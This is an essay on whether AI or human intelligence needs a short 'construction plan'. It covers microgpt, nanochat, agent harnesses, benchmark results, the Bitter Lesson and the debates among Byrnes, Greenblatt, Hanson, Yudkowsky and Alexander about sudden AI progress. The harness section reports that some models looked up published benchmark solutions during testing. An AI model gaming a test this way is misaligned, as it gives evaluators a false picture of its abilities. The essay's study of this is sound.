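GPT-4o and o1 predicted text equally well after pretraining, but o1 ended up much more capable. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, yet it scored below o1 and o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that progress on Epoch's own index accelerated in 2024, around when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

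"Algorithmic" improvements of this kind need not make the architecture more complex. An extra stage of reinforcement learning adds a learning procedure and a source of rewards to the construction plan, but it can leave the network's layout unchanged. A better balance of data and network size changes only a ratio. Better training text can make the learned content richer without adding a module. Some improvements even shorten the plan. The simpler rescaling formula in Gundlach and colleagues' transformer leaves out a step, and TRM got better results than HRM with half as many networks.

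Other improvements do add parts. A mixture-of-experts model needs one mechanism to choose which parts of the network, called experts, handle each token, and another to spread the work among them. Even so, the plan can describe one expert and specify the number of copies, and training then makes the copies different.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view of the field as a whole in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He says that modern AI may look like a collection of techniques for separate abilities, but that most of these techniques draw on "a much simpler and less interpretable process", training a predictor on a very large body of data. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 shows how much the additional methods can contribute. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether these methods have made the plan much longer, because the leading companies keep most details of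 their training secret.

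## How much of today's AI systems is simple

The leading AI companies keep most of their training methods secret, but other developers have published enough to estimate how long a description of such a system would have to be. The description would cover the network, the code that trains it, the text it learns from, later training on particular tasks, and the harness (the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act). Some of these parts fit on a few pages, while others run to terabytes.

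### A language model in 200 lines

In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a 200-line program that trains a small transformer and generates text with it. It is written in plain Python without a neural-network library, so it relies on very little ready-made code. Karpathy says the file contains the full algorithm behind models like ChatGPT, and that everything else in those models is there for efficiency.

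The program learns from about 32,000 first names by predicting the next letter. Fewer than 50 of its lines describe the network. For each letter, the network looks up 16 numbers that represent the letter and 16 that represent its position, then adds the two lists. A step called attention brings in information from earlier letters, and two layers of simple units process the result. The network then gives a probability to each of the 26 letters and to a marker for the start or end of a name.

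In the attention step, the network calculates three short lists of numbers for each letter: a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. It compares the current letter's query with every key so far:

weight on letter *j* = exp(**q**·**k**ⱼ / √*d*) ÷ Σᵢ exp(**q**·**k**ᵢ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists, which is 4 in this program, and **q**·**k** means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the network is given "emm" and has to predict the last letter of "emma". Karpathy suggests that its query might come to match the keys of recent vowels. To use invented numbers, if the query's product with the key for "e" is 4, and its products with the keys for the start marker and the two m's are 0, dividing by √4 gives 2 and 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.4 and exp(0) is 1, the "e" gets 7.4 ÷ 10.4, or 71 per cent of the weight, so its value contributes most to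 the result. Any such preference for vowels would come from training, which adjusts the numbers that produce the queries, keys and values until the predictions improve, rather than from a rule written into the program.

After about a minute of training on a laptop, the average loss falls from 3.3, which is what random guessing among 27 options would give, to about 2.37. The program then generates names such as "karia" and "lenne".

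At 40 characters per line, microgpt takes up 8 kilobytes, a fifth of Nielsen's thousand-line threshold. This doesn't prove Nielsen wrong, because *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* counts a computer as intelligent only if it matches or exceeds human thinking, and a network with 4,192 parameters that invents names is nowhere near that. Changing a few numbers in the file would make the network larger, but the program handles one number at a time and would be far too slow at any useful size.

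### From names to conversation

Karpathy released a more practical program, nanochat, in October 2025. It prepares text, trains a model, teaches it to hold a conversation and provides a web page for chatting with it. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, puts its length at around 8,000 lines. Training a model with 561 million parameters took four hours on eight rented chips and cost about $100. The model could hold a simple conversation but was not very reliable, and when asked about dogs, for example, it claimed to be a vet.

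Nanochat is eight times as long as Nielsen's threshold, and it also depends on PyTorch, a far larger library. But the algorithm needs only a small part of PyTorch. The most important part, which works out how each weight affects the loss, takes fewer than 50 lines in microgpt. PyTorch mainly makes nanochat faster.

By March 2026 the program could train a model about as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in two hours for about $48, compared with about $43,000 for the original. According to the project's guide, *nanochat*, users choose only the number of layers, and the program calculates the other main settings from that. The guide says that talking to the resulting model is like talking to a kindergartener.

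The guide also lists what made training faster. Changes to the network's depth, the precision of its arithmetic and the amount of text per step cut training time from 3.04 to 2.76 hours. Switching to a different collection of text then cut it to 2.02 hours. The switch saved more than twice as much time as the other changes combined but added almost no code.

Commercial models differ from these small programs in many ways. Karpathy's list includes carefully filtered text, tokens that stand for pieces of words, newer ways to encode word order, mixture-of-experts layers, thousands of chips and reinforcement learning. He says none of this alters the core algorithm. That fairly describes the network, but it understates how much the later training contributes, since o1 is far more capable than GPT-4o without predicting text any better.

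### Two open recipes

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026), which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. The technical report on its architecture, data, training, serving and evaluation is 47 pages long (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). At 3,000 characters per page, that is about 140 kilobytes, or three and a half times Nielsen's threshold. The full recipe must be longer, because a report of this length can't include all the code, let alone the data.

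*K2-Horizon* (2026) accompanies a more complete release of six models with their training data, code, logs and intermediate versions. The pretraining text includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data (text generated by other models), or 40 terabytes at four bytes per token. The developers chose the mixture of text by predicting how well a full-sized model trained on it would score on benchmarks.

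The later training is the least uniform part of this recipe. For the largest model, the developers used reinforcement learning to train separate experts for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, which included learning when not to answer. They then merged the experts' weights into one network and trained it further on selected examples.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score the results. A program can score a sum by comparing two numbers, but scoring a business report takes much more elaborate instructions. These scoring rules are built-in goals, much like the inborn cost functions that Marblestone and colleagues proposed for the brain, so they belong to the construction plan. A recipe with thousands of tasks and scoring rules could therefore make the plan long even if the network were as plain as microgpt's. All five experts end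 up in the same set of weights, so the specialisation doesn't leave separate modules in this case.

### Small and large harnesses

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to act on a computer. One of the smallest, mini-SWE-agent, sends the model a description of the task, and the model replies with a command. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. The agent is 100 lines long, plus another 100 for the parts that connect it to a model and a computer, according to the project's guide, *mini-swe-agent*.

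Commercial harnesses are thousands of times longer. Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, had around 500,000 lines of source code when the company accidentally published it in March 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues 2026), which examines the code of eleven harnesses, estimates that OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines and counts about 5,000 for the whole mini-SWE-agent project.

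Small harnesses do well on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. SWE-bench, which makes the test, reported 65 per cent for one small harness, mini-SWE-agent, in July 2025. By September 2026 the same harness scored 97.0 per cent with the model Claude Opus 5, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The harness was still tiny, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from better models. Two older models did better in it than in their makers' own harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6 per cent, against 85.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6, against 76.4 in Codex.

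Some of these gaps could be luck, because the same model in the same harness solves a different set of problems each time. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared changing the harness with rerunning the test. They tried seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and a third harness, OpenCode. They blocked internet access because in early trials the DeepSeek and Qwen models had often looked up the published solution.

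On the 45 hardest problems, a second run of the same system typically changed 13 per cent of the results from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching the harness also changed 13 per cent, while switching the model changed 26 per cent. On a larger set of problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points on average across four models.

The choice of harness did matter with some models. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, probably because it didn't ask the model to continue when a long response got cut off. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest problems. Mini-SWE-agent has no way to shorten a conversation that exceeds the model's context limit. In one run this ended 11 of 45 attempts, though most were on problems that the other harnesses also failed.

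Most of the code in a large harness does other jobs, which Barbaste and colleagues say are mainly safety, convenience for users and support for extensions. About three-fifths of OpenCode's source is its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and tools for other developers. A company may need all this to sell a product, but the code is weak evidence of how complex an intelligent system has to be.

A harness like mini-SWE-agent can be as short as 200 lines because it relies on software that already exists, much as the cake recipe can leave out the physics of ovens. Its single tool gives the model access to a whole computer, with programs for searching files, editing text, running tests and tracking versions. People wrote those programs over decades, and together they are far longer than any harness. Soar's developers had to build an episodic memory into the architecture, whereas a model with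 a computer can save notes in a file.

### What these systems can do

Vals AI has stopped running SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, on new models because the leading scores are close to the maximum. The same general recipe also produces ability outside programming. One DeepSeek model completed 87 to 89 per cent of a set of spreadsheet tasks and 71 to 76 per cent of a set of hard data-analysis tasks, depending on which of Liu and Han's three harnesses it used. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 scored 91.2 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web.

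Performance is much less even on longer tasks. On SWE-Marathon, a harder software test, Kimi K3 scored 42.0 per cent and Claude Fable 5 scored 35.0. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026) gave models 58 chains of programming requests. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39, GPT-5.6 Sol 32 and Kimi K3 30. Models also broke software that had worked before, in 15 chains for Claude Opus 5.5 and 27 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

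None of the three larger harnesses that the study tried raised the score of any of its four models above what the model achieved with mini-SWE-agent, and several lowered it. The weakness therefore seems to lie mostly in the models. We can't tell from this whether they need more training of the same kind or an additional mechanism, such as a better way to keep track of what earlier changes depend on.

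### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" gives a historical argument for building in as little as possible. In chess, many researchers tried to capture how strong players understand the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened about 20 years later in Go, where learning from self-play was also important. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

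Sutton sees the same pattern each time. Built-in knowledge helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it replace the earlier ones. He names two such methods, search and learning.

The essay also argues that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. Sutton could therefore agree with Minsky that the adult mind is complex, while still objecting to building in its contents by hand.

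The history is good evidence that hand-written knowledge tends to lose in the long run. It is weaker evidence that the design of the learner hardly matters, because people invented the transformer, and replacing the LSTM with it saved an enormous amount of compute. Stockfish still combines a learned evaluation of positions with a search that people designed. Sutton's examples from games also involve programs that can generate their own experience.

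### The human knowledge in the data

Anna Rogers, who studies language processing, develops that last point in ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026). Sutton warns researchers against building in their own knowledge of a subject, but his warning doesn't cover knowledge that enters through the training data. A chess program can select its own practice positions, but a language model learns from text that people wrote, and the quality of that text depends on why they wrote it. Rogers concludes that language models work because of the scale of human data, not just the scale of computation.

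Sutton is unsure whether language models are an example of his lesson. In a September 2025 podcast interview that Rogers quotes, he called them a way of using massive computation but added that "they're also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He wondered whether systems that learn from their own experience would eventually overtake them.

Kolmogorov complexity makes the contrast with AlphaZero precise. Training is a computation, so anyone with the code, the data and the random starting numbers could repeat it and get the same weights, provided the hardware behaves identically each time. It follows that

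*K*(weights) ≤ *K*(code) + *K*(data) + *K*(random numbers) + *c*

where *K* is Kolmogorov complexity and *c* is a small constant. AlphaZero's data are games that it plays against itself, so they follow from the code and the random numbers. A short program can supply suitable random-looking numbers. All of AlphaZero's millions of weights therefore have a very short description, although unpacking it takes a great deal of computation. No short program is known that produces the world's books and web pages, so the same reasoning gives no such short description for a language model.

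The formula also supports Rogers's claim that synthetic text doesn't remove the dependence on people. The 10 trillion synthetic tokens in K2-Horizon's data cannot contain more information than the models that generated them, the material those models received and the random numbers they used combined. Those models learned from human text. Generating more text can put that knowledge into a more useful form, but it doesn't create an independent source of knowledge.

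Rogers goes too far, though, in calling humans the only possible source of high-quality data for language models. When a program can check a proof or test a piece of software, a model can attempt many problems and learn from the ones it gets right. This is closer to how AlphaZero learned. People still supply many of the problems, and the model starts with what it learned from their writing, but its correct solutions can be new.

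Another objection from Rogers is harder to answer. Developers now run "data ablations", in which they compare collections of text and keep the one that gives the best scores on chosen tests. In Rogers's view, developers who once wrote hundreds of patterns by hand now sample hundreds of examples of each pattern instead. The comparison is a little unfair, because a developer can choose a good collection without knowing what the model will learn from it. But choosing data to produce particular abilities is a form of design, even if it doesn't appear in the code.

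### Skills built in one at a time

In a December 2025 essay on AI progress, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that laboratories were building skills into their models one by one. He described an industry of companies that make practice environments, where models learn tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in a spreadsheet. People don't have to rehearse every program they may use, because they can learn on the job. Patel thought that if models would soon learn on the job too, so much advance preparation would be pointless.

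K2-Horizon's separate experts fit this description well. Rogers reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly thinks reinforcement learning after pretraining currently requires more knowledge engineering than pretraining does. Skills learned through such training can also be narrow. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on examples from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, far more than models without this training.

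In November 2026, Patel wrote in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, partly because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

The speed of progress is evidence against the idea that building in skills must be slow. But laboratories may still be building them in, and AI systems can help create the practice tasks. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because software can check many answers and one scoring method can work for a huge number of problems. Patel's original argument would be much weaker if most of the new ability in other subjects came from equally general methods. But the plan would keep growing, even as the models improved, if each subject needed its own tasks and scoring rules.

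### Structure that nobody designed

A trained network can contain specialised parts even when the plan has none. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used a simplified copy of the network to identify features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) and work out how they influence one another.

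When adding two numbers, the model follows two paths at once, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that works out its last digit. The second path includes a feature that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and this feature favours answers ending in 5. Combining "somewhere near 90" with "ends in 5" gives 95. The same feature was also active in texts with no written sum, such as a journal reference where the model could predict the year from the volume number.

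The researchers changed the activity of features in the original model to check that the features had the expected effects. This is stronger evidence than the probes of AlphaZero, which could only show correlations. Still, the simplified copy doesn't capture everything the model does, and the method gives a satisfying explanation for only some of the prompts they tried.

The model's last-digit adder came from training a repetitive network on text, and nobody wrote it into the code. Human text may have influenced which circuits formed, but it doesn't seem to have determined them. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

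### Counting the data as plan or as experience

The layers can be compared by using 40 characters per line of code, four bytes per token of text and two bytes per weight:

| Part of the system | Example | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | microgpt, under 50 lines | 2 kilobytes |
| Network with its training procedure | microgpt, 200 lines | 8 kilobytes |
| Small harness | mini-SWE-agent, 200 lines | 8 kilobytes |
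| Training program for a simple chatbot | nanochat, 8,000 lines | 320 kilobytes |
| Commercial harness | Claude Code, 500,000 lines | 20 megabytes |
| Main training text for a simple chatbot | nanochat | 24 gigabytes |
| Learned weights | Kimi K3 | 5.6 terabytes |
| Synthetic training text | K2-Horizon | 40 terabytes |

Nielsen's threshold is 40 kilobytes, and the functional part of the human genome is about 64 megabytes. The network designs and small harnesses fall below both figures. Claude Code, with half a million lines, is less than a third of the size of our functional DNA, though code and DNA use very different languages. Training text and learned weights are far larger than both figures. The leading companies don't publish the tasks and scoring rules for their later training, so its size is unknown.

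Whether the whole system counts as simple depends mostly on whether its training text counts as experience or as part of the plan. If the text is experience, the combined plan for nanochat and mini-SWE-agent is about 330 kilobytes, and the plan for a frontier system might be tens of megabytes. If the text is part of the plan, K2-Horizon's synthetic data alone makes its plan about 600,000 times as large as our functional DNA.

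One good reason to treat text as experience is that children also learn from other people's words, which nobody counts as part of their genome. But developers filter, generate and mix their text to get particular results, whereas a genome doesn't determine which books a child will read.

It seems most reasonable to count the text itself as experience and the developers' choices as part of the plan. Those choices include the filters, the proportions of each kind of text, and the tasks and scoring rules for later training. A list of proportions may be a few lines long, while a large set of specialised tasks could be longer than all the code. The plan is therefore fairly short for a model that learns mainly by predicting text, and longer for one whose developers train it separately for each kind of work.

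However, a short plan of this kind works only if a huge written record already exists. Language models show that a few general mechanisms can acquire a wide range of abilities from what people have written down, but not that the same mechanisms could have produced that knowledge without a written record to learn from, as humans did over thousands of years.

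## The dispute over an undiscovered simple core

Some researchers suspect that the brain has a way of learning that language models lack, because the first people to write had no written record to learn from. Nobody has built or fully described such a method, so the case for it rests on expert argument. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because an argument that depends on several plausible steps fails if any one of them is wrong. If an argument has five independent steps, each 80 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about a third.

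### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues for an undiscovered learning method from four premises:

1. The whole cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, which starts from random settings.
2. The plan for the brain has to fit in the genome, which is small.
3. Little evolution took place between chimpanzees and humans.
4. One brain design, without modification, took up farming, science, computers and rockets, although none of these resembles life on the African savannah.

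He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and then makes two further claims:

5. Language models lack this core, and companies make up for it with huge amounts of compute and engineering.
6. Once someone finds the core, progress will be sudden and will need little compute.

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could train a human-level system from scratch. He thinks getting from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The forecast *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes is much less sure when the method will be discovered, and suggests 5 to 25 years.

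### Do the premises lead to a simple core?

The first premise goes further than the evidence. Cortical areas share a broad anatomical pattern, but that can't show that they share a learning rule. Byrnes points out that dozens of theories disagree about what the cortex's layers do, and that the simulations based on them are toy models. He says a correct and complete theory would give us a simulation that could do everything the cortex does. That is true, but a theory with the right learning rule could still produce a poor simulation if it left out the inborn signals that guide a child's learning or if the simulation was too small.

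The genome is small compared with a list of the brain's connections, but its functional part could hold a program 1,600 times as long as Nielsen's thousand lines. Byrnes doesn't say how long a "simple(ish)" core could be, so we can't use the second premise to judge whether he is right.

The third premise shows that the last step to human intelligence was short, but the whole plan could still be long. The premise also gives some support to the companies Byrnes disagrees with. If apes became humans largely by growing bigger brains, size can bring new abilities without a new principle, which is roughly what those companies are counting on.

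The fourth premise is the strongest. Eight billion people share basically one brain design, and a person can get much better at operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, without any change to that design. Any theory of the mind has to explain this generality, but a long plan with hundreds of mechanisms could be just as general as a short one. Inventing science also took accumulated knowledge as well as a good learner.

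Byrnes also argues that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, but a language model trained on text with no grammar would not. Deaf children in Nicaragua, for example, created a language after new schools brought them together. This difference is real, but it doesn't clearly support a simple core, because many linguists explain such cases by inborn machinery specific to language, which would be one of Minsky's specialised parts.

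### The Riemann hypothesis

One objection to Byrnes is that if a much better method existed, someone would have found it by now because it would make so much money. He replied in 2025 that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. He added that many proofs are hard to discover but look elegant in hindsight, and that the core of intelligence might be similar.

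On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). There is no version for human readers. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

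Part of Byrnes's analogy holds. A proof was possible all along, yet nobody found one for 167 years despite the promise of fame and money, so a powerful learning method could also exist without anyone having found it. But this proof is not an elegant idea that everybody had missed. Mathematicians may later find a shorter one, but for now the example suggests that a hard problem can have a very long answer.

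The way Alpöge found the proof also counts against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain helpful research tools, in the same category as a search engine or a programming library, while people discovered the next method. Claude did far more than a search engine could, although Alpöge spent months guiding it. Torres also mentions 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

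Learning methods, like proofs, are fairly easy to test, since a researcher can train a network and measure how well it does. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the approach to extend to anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. If so, language models might find Byrnes's core even though they lack it themselves. Byrnes had allowed for this possibility but said it would matter little to him, because he is mainly concerned with what happens after the discovery.

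In *My AGI safety research*, published two weeks after the proof, Byrnes (2026) still describes the "secret sauce" of human intelligence as a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, different from language models and more powerful. The proof doesn't refute this. One of his tests for human-level AI was whether it could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help, and Alpöge helped a great deal with the proof. But Byrnes went further in 2025, saying that language models would never manage such projects. That claim is the least supported step in his argument, and he chose not to argue for it in the essay.

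### A short guide that took years to write

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes in the Alignment Forum comments that much of a modern language model also has a simple core, which a 30-page guide could convey, yet reaching today's models took many years of research. Karpathy's 200-line program supports the claim that the core is simple. Greenblatt also thinks that the brain looks much more complex than a language model, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch.

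A short program can be very hard to find. Nielsen's thousand lines of code take up about 320,000 bits, so there are 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible files of that length, a number with more than 96,000 digits. Researchers don't guess at random, and they can study brains for clues, but they could know that the answer is short without knowing how close they are to it.

Greenblatt also expects the new method to mature gradually. People would have a weak version first, which they could combine with language models or run on enormous clusters of chips. He thinks someone would use such a cluster to train a system that could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

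Byrnes had compared the new method to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring up to the level of a skilled human but very little more to take far beyond it. Greenblatt replied that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. He also estimated how much compute that range covers. In Go, he thinks, each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's compute raised its skill by about 2 to 4 standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how much human players differ. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it, which leaves a gap of 5.5:

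increase in compute = 10^(5.5 ÷ gain per tenfold increase)

With a gain of 4, closing the gap takes about 24 times as much compute, and with a gain of 2, it takes about 560 times as much. Greenblatt's rough range is 30 to 300 times. For AI that is matching top humans, he expects a gain of only about 1.2, which would raise the figure to about 38,000 times. These are rough guesses about one game, but they show how a method could keep the same simple core and still need much more compute to improve.

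Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's method must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. The commenter concluded that a partial copy of the method should partly work. Someone else pointed out that engineers also developed the modern steam engine step by step, but a person copying one piece by piece might have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

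Byrnes accepts that there will be weak versions. He thinks they won't do anything language models can't already do until researchers have nearly finished, so nobody will be impressed until then. This could happen, but it would make the leap smaller as well as later, because the better language models get, the less a new method can add when it overtakes them.

In February 2026, Byrnes returned to Greenblatt's objection in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The question is whether engineers quickly get close to the best a new method can do with their data and hardware, or keep finding refinements for thousands of person-years that eventually multiply its efficiency many times over. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the first view. By his estimate, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have added up to less than a tenfold gain, or roughly 30 per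 cent a year, excluding the transformer and the later correction to the balance of data and model size. Gundlach and colleagues also found only small gains from most later refinements.

But that estimate leaves out better training data and reinforcement learning, which people spent years working on. Byrnes replies that his new method would not depend on training data in the same way, and that such analogies are not very strong evidence for either side.

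### Hanson's toolbox

The economist Robin Hanson has an explanation of human generality that needs no simple core. He starts with single-celled organisms, some of which can live in a wide range of environments because they make many more enzymes than they need at any one time. Making them takes extra resources, but it produces many combinations that natural selection can act on when conditions change.

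Hanson suggests that the human brain is similar. It has an unusually large set of mental tools, each perhaps finely made for a particular task, and some simple, general ways of searching for useful combinations. The search happens partly through evolution, partly through individual learning, and partly through culture. On this theory, culture began to grow rapidly once early humans had enough mental tools, or good enough ones, to copy one another reliably.

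The toolbox explains several facts that people often credit to a general learner. A child who loses half of the brain can find new combinations of the remaining tools. People also tend to use less of the brain for a task as they get better at it, which Hanson would expect if practice shows them which tools they need. A general learner could also produce both effects, so they don't help us choose between the theories.

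The genome has room to specify many mental tools, but a brain could also learn some of them, as Claude 3.5 Haiku learned its circuit for adding last digits. So the adult mind might contain a large set of tools, as Hanson argues, even if the plan for building it is short.

### The 2008 debate

If intelligence is mostly a collection of tools, AI should improve fairly steadily, with an occasional jump when somebody finds a very useful one. Hanson argued for steady progress in 2008, in a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might build a program able to improve itself. Each improvement would make the program better at finding the next, and it could overtake the rest of the world within weeks or less. Hanson thought that capable AI would need a mass of knowledge and many modest improvements from many groups. These groups would trade with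 and copy one another, so none would get far ahead. He defended the Cyc project because Lenat, its founder, took the need for knowledge seriously.

Language models have proved Hanson and Yudkowsky each partly right. Hanson was right that AI would need a huge amount of knowledge, and the models came from large companies with close rivals instead of one team in a basement. But the models acquired their knowledge through one general learning procedure, while Cyc's staff spent decades entering knowledge by hand. The models' way of learning fits better with Yudkowsky's emphasis on finding the right design.

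Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap even though he had argued against a simple core in "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a paper he wrote in 2002 and published in 2007. He described the search for a single principle behind intelligence as "physics envy". In his own theory, intelligence came from many specialised processes that depend on one another, arranged in five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A program that could rewrite its own parts might still improve very quickly, however many parts it had.

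Byrnes believes in a simple core and expects a sudden leap even if AI never improves itself. He says that by the time an AI is good enough at research to improve itself, the critical step will already have happened.

### Alexander's count of discoveries

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) responds to the view that AI is nothing to worry about yet because language models will need to be replaced. He lists six landmarks leading to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step before answering in 2024. A replacement would probably still be a neural network, since the brain is one too. The question is how soon people might make another discovery as big as the transformer or deep learning.

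He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted so far. One version of the rule fits all of his figures. If *T* years have passed since the last discovery of a given size, then

P(no new one for at least *t* more years) = *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

The chance of a discovery reaches one half when *t* equals *T*. The transformer was nine years old in 2026 and deep learning was sixteen, so Alexander's median estimates are nine years for another advance like the transformer and sixteen for another like deep learning. The chance is 25 per cent within a third of *T*, or about three years for the first and five for the second. Alexander emphasises these early dates, but the same formula gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 27 years for the first and 48 for the second.

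The rule uses only one date, so its estimate depends heavily on which discovery we start from. If step-by-step reasoning counts as a new paradigm, the middle estimate falls to two years. The list also can't show that the plan for a language model is short, because it leaves out many smaller inventions and all the failures. But big ideas can arrive decades apart, as the 43 years between the second and third on the list show.

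Alexander thinks a new method would spread faster today than the transformer did. He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on building larger systems, and companies now have the computers for that. He expects them to look seriously at alternatives only when language models stop improving. He thinks progress would then resume at about the same rate after a few months of confusion. Byrnes also expects a new method, but he predicts a sharp break from the old trend because he thinks the method will need very little compute.

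### What a short plan implies about speed

A simple plan has fewer consequences for the speed of AI progress than this debate might suggest:

| Conclusion | What it needs besides a short plan |
|---|---|
| The method is easy to copy once someone publishes it | Almost nothing |
| Someone will find it soon | Researchers are already close, or AI can do much of the searching |
| Training will be cheap | The method uses compute efficiently |
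| Progress will be sudden | Early versions achieve little, and few refinements separate them from the finished method |
| One small group will get far ahead | Sudden progress, and rivals who can't copy the method in time |

Solomonoff induction has an extremely short plan, but no computer can run it. Byrnes guesses that his method would need a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that went into GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he suggests for training. But the factor of a thousand rests on his opinions about what the brain computes, not on the simplicity of the plan.

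Earlier breakthroughs also make it look less likely that someone could discover a simple core with little compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, and Epoch AI says the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for its low training cost, work best at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds the same pattern in many past improvements. So a researcher with one gaming chip might try the right method and see nothing special about it. The brain proves that a human-level learner can fit inside a skull, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find that design.

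The claim in the first row weakens the claim in the last, because a method that fits in an email is hard to keep secret. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people or groups could train such a system once the method is known. His case for one group getting far ahead therefore depends on the leap happening before the others can catch up.

A complex plan wouldn't guarantee slow progress either, though it used to be reasonable to assume that people would need decades to write anything with millions of intricate parts. Alpöge and Claude produced 17 million lines of correct proof in months, so AI may be able to build a long plan quickly if there is a reliable way to test the parts.
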